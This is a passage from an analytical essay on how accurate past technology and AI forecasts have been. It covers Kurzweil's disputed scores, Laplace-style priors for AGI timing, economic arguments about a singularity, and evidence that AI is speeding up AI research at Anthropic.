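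Most forecasters also failed to record how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence, but not for someone who claimed 90%. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time, to show whether a correct forecast was impressive or obvious. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or paid for even the best-known forecasting exercises never checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to worry about being wrong.

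Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up to the 2013 paper from the same researchers, but it was also disappointing. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This makes no sense for some forecasts, such as one from 1987 that 52% of German women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. If the share had first reached 52% in 1980 and was 52% again in 1990, the forecast would be right but would be scored as ten years off. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

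The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts carefully worded questions about politics and economics, with horizons of up to 25 years. However, the results he published in 2005 mostly covered horizons of five years or less. People often cite them as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than the claim had led him to expect.

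### How Kurzweil can score 86% or 7%

The 86% figure comes from Kurzweil's own grading. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, publicised it as 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score is 78%.

In early 2010, Kurzweil assessed 108 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, explains that "essentially correct" meant that the predictions would come true within a few years, so Kurzweil was counting 13 predictions that had not yet come true as successes.

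The engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited, and found that 7% were accurate. The two scores may not cover the same predictions, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. A passage from the 1999 book, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, shows how much the score depends on who is judging. Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 people would mainly use portable computers, far lighter and thinner than those of 1999. Personal computers would come in many shapes and commonly be part of clothing and jewellery. People would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, joined in a "body LAN" (local area network).

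| Claim about 2009 | Generous judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| People mainly use portable computers, now much lighter and thinner | Correct | Correct |
| Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes | Correct | Correct |
| They are commonly part of clothing and jewellery | Correct, because a watch or bank card may contain a chip | Wrong, because hardly anyone wore a personal computer |
| People typically have at least a dozen computers on or around them | Correct, if every chip in a phone, camera, card and key counts | Wrong, because most people carried one or two things they would call a computer |
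| These computers form a network | Correct, because a phone could connect to a wireless earpiece | Wrong, because the other devices were not connected |

Kurzweil gets five out of five from the generous judge and two from the strict one. A judge who treats the whole passage as a single prediction could give him zero, so the score also depends on how the judge divides the text into predictions.

The strict judge has the better case here, because "typically" and "commonly" should describe what most people do. Kurzweil often defended predictions with these words by showing that a product existed. For example, he predicted that people would commonly use translation software on the telephone by 2009, and cited as support smartphone apps released at the very end of that year. Rennie complained that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

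A prediction can also be read so generously that it describes only what was already happening. In 2005 Kurzweil said that "computers will disappear" by 2010. They did not literally disappear. If he meant only that small devices would take over some of their work, this had already begun, since people in his audience could have owned a BlackBerry.

Some of Kurzweil's claims fail even when the wording is clear. He maintained that many, perhaps most, of the chips made in 2009 were three-dimensional, but a 2008 market survey projected that even in 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

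Stuart Armstrong, who had helped compile the study of 257 AI predictions, tried to reduce the influence of any one judge by asking volunteers to grade predictions from the 1999 book. They split the predictions for 2009 about evenly between right and wrong, but judged more than half of those for 2019 plainly false. The same forecaster made both sets in the same year, so the comparison suggests that accuracy fell as the predictions looked further ahead, as Fye and colleagues found in their much larger collection. The volunteers' verdict on 2009 is probably fairer than either 86% or 7%, because it combines the opinions of several people who had not made the predictions.

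Kurzweil has kept his dates for human-level AI and the singularity, but Luu shows that he has moved others. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, eighteen years after his original deadline. He started from the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, but the actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

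### Other futurists

Luu graded Kurzweil as part of a review of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, made predictions that Luu found mostly too vague to score. According to Luu, the weak forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and seldom examined their past mistakes.

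For contrast, Luu added people remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu acknowledges that choosing people from memory introduces bias. Caplan's score also shows why the lack of a baseline matters, because a forecaster can be right every time by predicting that unlikely things won't happen.

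The same difficulty affects Kurzweil's most admired prediction. In 1990 he wrote that early in the 21st century people would use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and information services. He was right, but when he wrote, France already had almost three million terminals connected to Minitel, an online service for buying train tickets, looking up telephone numbers and exchanging messages. Rennie concludes that predicting an online society took no special foresight.

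### Were computing forecasts better?

All three of the large studies found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others, although they drew the boundaries differently.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Overall success | Computing or information | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | About 45% | About 80% | Below about 50% in each |
| Fye and colleagues | Hundreds | Up to 20 | 38% to 39% up to ten years, then 14% | Higher for computers and robots | Lower |
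| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | 76% | 87% | 65% |

Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. Quantitative methods have also had better results, which fits this explanation. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts did better for sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, but thought the reasons were far from obvious.

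If Albright is right, forecasts about computers are not much more accurate than others unless they follow from something measurable. Falling prices made it reasonable to expect that most businesses would use computers, but they were much weaker evidence about whether people would want computers in their earrings. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any work a man can do was also about computing, but he had no measured trend to base it on.

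### Is "what" easier than "when"?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods predicted the dates most accurately.

Part of the gap between predicting whether something will happen and predicting when is unavoidable. A forecaster can never score lower on events than on dates, because getting the date right requires getting the event right. Extra time also helps only the event score, since a prediction can still come true twenty years late. A better reason to believe in the difference is that the two methods were good at different things. Experts may know which inventions are feasible without knowing when somebody will pay for them.

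Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did little better than non-experts, so the advantage that Fye and colleagues found for expert opinion may not hold everywhere.

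### Do the errors lean early or late?

Fye and colleagues reported that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay saw a different pattern in the 1967 forecasts of Kahn's institute. He wrote that anyone who had extended the trends of the time would have expected far too much from new materials, transport, drugs and changes in daily life, and too little from electronics. He noted that automated department stores were technically feasible, but customers did not want them.

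These findings are compatible, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out across a large collection of forecasts. But a balance between early and late may also leave out many predictions that were too optimistic, because researchers can measure how late an invention was only after it arrives. Undersea colonies, for example, haven't been built, so nobody can yet say how many years off those predictions were. The studies therefore don't support a single correction, such as adding ten years to every forecast.

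### Why a singularity is a different kind of forecast

The success rates describe collections of forecasts, mostly about particular products and abilities, whereas a singularity would be one event that has never happened before. Muehlhauser notes that forecasters usually do well to start from a base rate, but some events have no relevant base rate. So neither the 80% success rate for computing in Albright's study nor the 14% in the study by Fye and colleagues is the probability that a singularity will arrive on time.

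Some parts of a singularity forecast resemble forecasts that researchers have scored for accuracy. Kurzweil's claims about the price of computing power extend a measured trend, and forecasts of that kind have been the most accurate. He also expected machines to then transform human life, which is a forecast about technology's effects, a kind that Wise found less reliable. None of the studies covers a close equivalent of the step between the two, in which machines begin to improve themselves.

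Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important inventions that their forecasters had failed to predict. Forecasters can therefore score well on the weapons they expected and still miss the most important breakthrough, which is what a forecaster of the singularity most needs to foresee.

The scoring rule would also matter as much for singularity forecasts as it does for ordinary ones. Under the 30% rule, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 would succeed if it arrived from 2020 to 2038, and his 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 would succeed if it came from 2033 to 2057. Judges, who could not agree on whether people wore computers in 2009, would still have to agree on what counts as human-level AI or a singularity.

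## How much should failed dates count against a near date today?

Failed dates are a reason to start with a low probability that AI will match people soon. How low depends on what one expected at the outset, and on whether one counts the years that have passed or the research done in them. Direct evidence can then raise or lower that probability. There is more of it now than a few years ago, mostly about whether AI speeds up AI research, but the most striking findings concern one company, and outsiders can't fully check them.

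### Dates that recede without a mistake

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate of 3%. The average wait is then 1 divided by 0.03, or about 33 years, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who knew this rate would have predicted AGI in 1993 if asked in 1960, in 2023 if asked in 1990, and in 2059 if asked in 2026. Her date would have moved a year later every year, and a critic could have listed many failed dates even though she calculated each one correctly.

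Nobody knows the real annual chance of success, but the wait so far is evidence about it. AI research began in 1956, seventy years ago. If the chance had been 10% every year, the probability of seventy years without success would be 0.9⁷⁰, or about 1 in 1,600. At 3% it would be 12%, and at 1% about 50%. The wait therefore practically rules out a constant 10%, counts mildly against 3% and is very weak evidence about 1%.

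### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, then after n failures the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Counting each year since 1956 as one failure gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the coming year.

The chance that the next m years also pass without success is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For twenty years this is 71/91, which leaves a 22% chance of AGI by 2046. The chance of no success falls to one half (71/142) after 71 years, so the median date is 2097.

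A person who applied the rule in 1976, after twenty years without success, would have found a median wait of 21 years, and so a median date of 1997. Each further year without success moves the median date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the lower estimate of the rate lengthens the median wait.

But Laplace's starting assumption doesn't suit AI. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Much of what we seem to learn from the next seventy years is that these odds were far too high, which most people could have recognized at the start.

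### Counting work instead of years

Tom Davidson tried to fix the rule in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors". A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He used little more than when the field began and how much effort has gone into it, and he deliberately left out how capable AI systems have become.

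Davidson mainly corrected the chance of success in the first year. He favoured around 1 in 300, after considering how often people achieve comparably ambitious research goals. The chance after n failures then becomes 1/(300 + n), which is 1/370 today. The chance of success within twenty years is about 5%, less than a quarter of Laplace's figure.

The correction also changes how much the failures matter, because people who never expected early success learn almost nothing from its absence. Seventy years without success cut the annual chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72 under Laplace's assumption, but a starting chance of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 370.

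Davidson also questioned whether the year is the right unit. In 1960 there were few researchers and their computers were weak, so a year of their work was a weaker attempt than a year of work today. The table applies Laplace's rule to three possible units. Its round numbers are based on the assumptions that the computing power used to train the largest AI system has doubled 62 times since 1956 and now doubles every six months, and that the number of researchers grows by 10% a year.

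| What counts as one attempt | Chance of AGI within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 22% | 71 years |
| A doubling of computing power | 39% | 31 years |
| A year's work by one researcher | 85% | 7 years |

None of these rows is a serious forecast. The middle row requires forty more doublings of computing power within twenty years, a trillionfold increase that nobody could pay for. The rule in the bottom row would also have given a median wait of about seven years in 1990 and in 2010, because when research effort grows at 10% a year, researchers do as much work in seven years as in all the years before.

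Davidson avoided that problem by counting each 1% increase in the total effort so far as one attempt, and he lowered the starting chances for the other units too. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Counting computing power gave higher figures than counting years, because much of the growth in computing was recent or still to come. The table and his range both suggest that the wait so far can't settle the question by itself, since a reasonable change of unit changes the answer several-fold.

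### Is it twenty failures or one?

A long list of failed dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because one fact can make several forecasts fail. If AGI did not exist in 1980, then Good's date of 1978 and Simon's of 1980 were both wrong. Someone who has already allowed for seventy years without AGI would be double-counting if they also treated each failed forecast as separate evidence.

The failed forecasts show that brilliant people who knew the field well could be confidently wrong, so an expert's confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. That is a reason to give little weight to a forecaster's date, but not to think AGI less likely than if the forecaster had said nothing.

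How much failed dates should count depends heavily on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Every forecast of human-level AI that has come due has failed, but that would be true until the first success, however near it was. Before 1997, every forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by a date already past had also failed. By contrast, forecasts of AI test scores made since 2021, when wrong, were usually too low. Neither class is obviously the right one for AGI, which is a much bigger step than passing a test but depends partly on the abilities that tests measure.

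### Quiggin's knife-edge

John Quiggin, a sceptic, does more than count failed forecasts. He introduced the October 2026 reprint of his review of Kurzweil by joking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke is weak as an argument, because with a constant 3.4% chance of arrival each year, the median wait would always be twenty years. His economic argument, which he had also posted in *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012), is better.

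It begins with the observation that rapid progress in computing had left much of life untouched. A haircut took as long as it had a century earlier, and Quiggin had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach him from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship. The effect of cheaper computing on the whole economy depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If computing becomes 1% cheaper and people buy more than 1% more of it, the elasticity is above one, and computing takes a growing share of the economy. If they buy less than 1% more, its share shrinks, and computers eventually do much the same things as before at almost no cost.

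Steady growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. If the elasticity is above one, more and more industries would improve as fast as computers. His example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. He thinks the elasticity is slightly above one and is unconvinced that the singularity is near, but he refuses to rule out extremely fast growth.

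In a comment on John Q's repost, J. W. Mason objected to the measurements. Between 2001 and 2011 the value of all the computers in the United States rose by 3%, while the official quantity rose by 133%, mostly because statisticians counted better machines as more machines. If they count one computer with twice the speed as two computers at half the price each, the measured elasticity will come out near one whatever buyers do. Mason concluded that no singularity was coming, but his objection is a stronger argument that nobody knows which side of the knife-edge the economy is on.

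At the end of November, Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to the current boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few activities, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case most of the money spent on data centres would be lost. He added that nobody could tell for sure, and that truly superintelligent agents would take over the economy. His argument therefore concerns the limits of cheap computing before such agents exist, and is of little help in predicting when they will.

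### Walsh's fast-thinking dog

Toby Walsh's 2016 arguments also concern runaway growth, not the arrival of superhuman AI, which he expected. Walsh adapts an idea of Vinge's, observing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Speed alone does not produce intelligence, which in people also takes years of experience and training. This is a fair reply to forecasters who consider only when hardware will match the brain.

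Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that doing a task well is different from being able to improve how one learns. He pointed out that neural networks had by then become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the methods used to train them, and people had made every advance in those methods. By 2026 researchers were using AI models to help develop the next ones, so his example is out of date, although people still direct the work.

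Walsh's argument from computational complexity has held up better because it is mathematical. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as many steps for every item added to it. A computer a million times as fast can then handle only twenty more items in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. And no computer can solve problems that mathematicians have proved undecidable, no matter how fast it is. But human researchers face the same limits and manage with approximations, as Walsh admits AI often does. His argument shows that intelligence has limits, but not that they are anywhere near the human level.

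### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle the dispute between sceptics and "transformationalists", their term for people who expect AI to transform society. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. On the last question, they imagine a race between innovations and the bottlenecks those innovations must overcome. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and leads to a singularity if innovations do. They cite work suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so that maintaining the same rate of progress takes ever more people.

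They place a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists, who must be right on all three questions. This is a good objection to anyone who calls the singularity inevitable, but a much weaker one to someone who calls it likely enough to prepare for. Someone who considered the three claims independent and gave each a 70% chance would still put the chance that all are true at 34%.

Sceptics also rely on historical curves, and their forecasts can fail too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini report that use is now around 92% in the United States and still rising. Modis had described his estimate as notional, but forecasting that growth will level off involves as much of an assumption about the future as forecasting that it will continue.

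Fisher and Severini also observe that belief in AGI is self-reinforcing, because companies and governments that expect it race to build it first. That makes the early failures a poorer guide to today's forecasts, since Simon's forecast did not lead anyone to spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to fulfil it.

Their claim that evidence can't settle the dispute was easier to defend when they made it in January 2025 than it is now. Although nobody can measure whether history is heading for a singularity, researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, and by how much.

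### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Sarma and colleagues had suggested that planners should rethink any assumption of a long wait if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If leading work under supervision counts as substantially automating it, Anthropic was about halfway to that mark.

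A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74), unless people also became quicker at the work they still lead.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In its November report, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff had given them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In an earlier review, METR (2026) also found that a survey of AI use at Anthropic gave little evidence about risk.

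People can even report that AI tools sped them up when the tools slowed them down. In a METR experiment from early 2025, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarizes, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. They estimated afterwards that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown probably no longer holds, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed.

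METR therefore relied mainly on measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main source for the claim that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled. On Anthropic's index of test results, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be multiplying progress by about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used.

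The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it leaves out doubts about the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.1, there would be hardly any speed-up to explain. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

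Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had jumped once and otherwise stayed the same. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain, but only METR and Anthropic have them.

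METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although a company about to sell shares might have been suspected of exaggerating its progress. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. He also cited METR's finding that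 AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### How strong the feedback has to be

AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Each improvement helps researchers work faster, but the remaining problems may be harder. If an improvement makes research 5% faster but the next one takes 8% more work to find, the next one takes about 3% longer (1.08/1.05), so progress slows even though AI is helping.

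If the same improvement makes research 12% faster, the next one takes about 3.6% less time (1.08/1.12), and so does every one after it. If the first step takes one month, infinitely many steps would fit into 28 months, though in reality researchers would still have to wait for chips and training runs. But a modest change in the strength of the feedback is enough to turn a gradual slowdown into a mathematical singularity.

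In September 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. METR's November report doesn't directly contradict this, because a doubling of the pace could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single step up to a new steady pace as researchers learned to use a better tool. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Further measurements will be more informative, because the feedback theory predicts that the pace will keep rising.

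Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises four objections that Ramez Naam had raised in September to the idea of an imminent explosion. Naam argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that the returns to research diminish, that acceleration would therefore need exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's findings are evidence against the last objection, at least at Anthropic. They do not refute the other three, and staff told METR that AI was still helping mostly as an assistant.

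The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. If so, part of the recent speed came from higher spending and would fade if investors stopped paying. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, since AI may also make research much cheaper, but it shows why rising test scores aren't enough to establish one.

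The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite by comparing AI research with mathematics. Smith quotes him as saying that AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. (The problem was Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI claimed in September to have solved.) Patel thinks AI improves suddenly wherever it can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research is such a field. The comparison is only partly convincing. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, whereas testing a new training method on the largest models may take weeks and cost millions of dollars. AI can practise on small experiments, but methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones.

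### When a false alarm lowers the odds

Some sceptics point to failed warnings of many kinds. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as catastrophes that were supposed to destroy civilisation and have not, and asks why so many people keep expecting one. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately. The list also mixes failed population forecasts with dangers that are still present, such as nuclear war.

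To see how much past false alarms should count, suppose someone thinks, before hearing any warning, that there is a 10% chance of AGI in the next ten years. Suppose also that if AGI were that close, there would be a 90% chance of hearing prominent warnings.

| Chance of the same warnings if AGI is not close | Chance of AGI within ten years after hearing them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 60% | 14% |
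| 90% | 10% |

False alarms are evidence that people issue warnings even when nothing is coming, so they move the reader down the table. In the bottom row, the warnings are worthless and the probability is back at its original 10%. It does not fall below that, because a worthless warning is no evidence either way.

Earlier failures can push the probability of a near date below its starting point if they reveal an obstacle that remains. When computers became supposedly fast enough to think but did not, researchers learned that speed was not sufficient. Since the 1960s they have also learned that seeing and handling ordinary objects is far harder to program than chess. That obstacle has shrunk, but robots have improved more slowly than experts expected. This counts against near dates for AI that can do physical work, but much less against near dates for AI that can do research on a computer.

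Failures also count when a new forecast rests on the same kind of evidence as an old one. I. J. Good based his 1962 date on his feelings, and the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported is not much better evidence. Test scores, task lengths and the pace of research at a company are a different kind of evidence, which Good and Simon did not have. But forecasts based on measurements can fail too. The doomsday equation of 1960 fitted its data well, but the process behind its curve changed within a decade. The same could happen to forecasts that extend METR's trend, which covers far fewer years.

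How much the new evidence should change someone's estimate still depends on the estimate they began with. Suppose we are five times as likely to see this evidence if AGI will arrive within twenty years than if it won't. Someone who began with Laplace's 22% should now put the chance of AGI within twenty years at about 58%, while someone who began with the 5% that follows from Davidson's starting chance should put it at about 21%. Nobody has measured that factor of five, and Naam and Patel would each replace it with a very different number.
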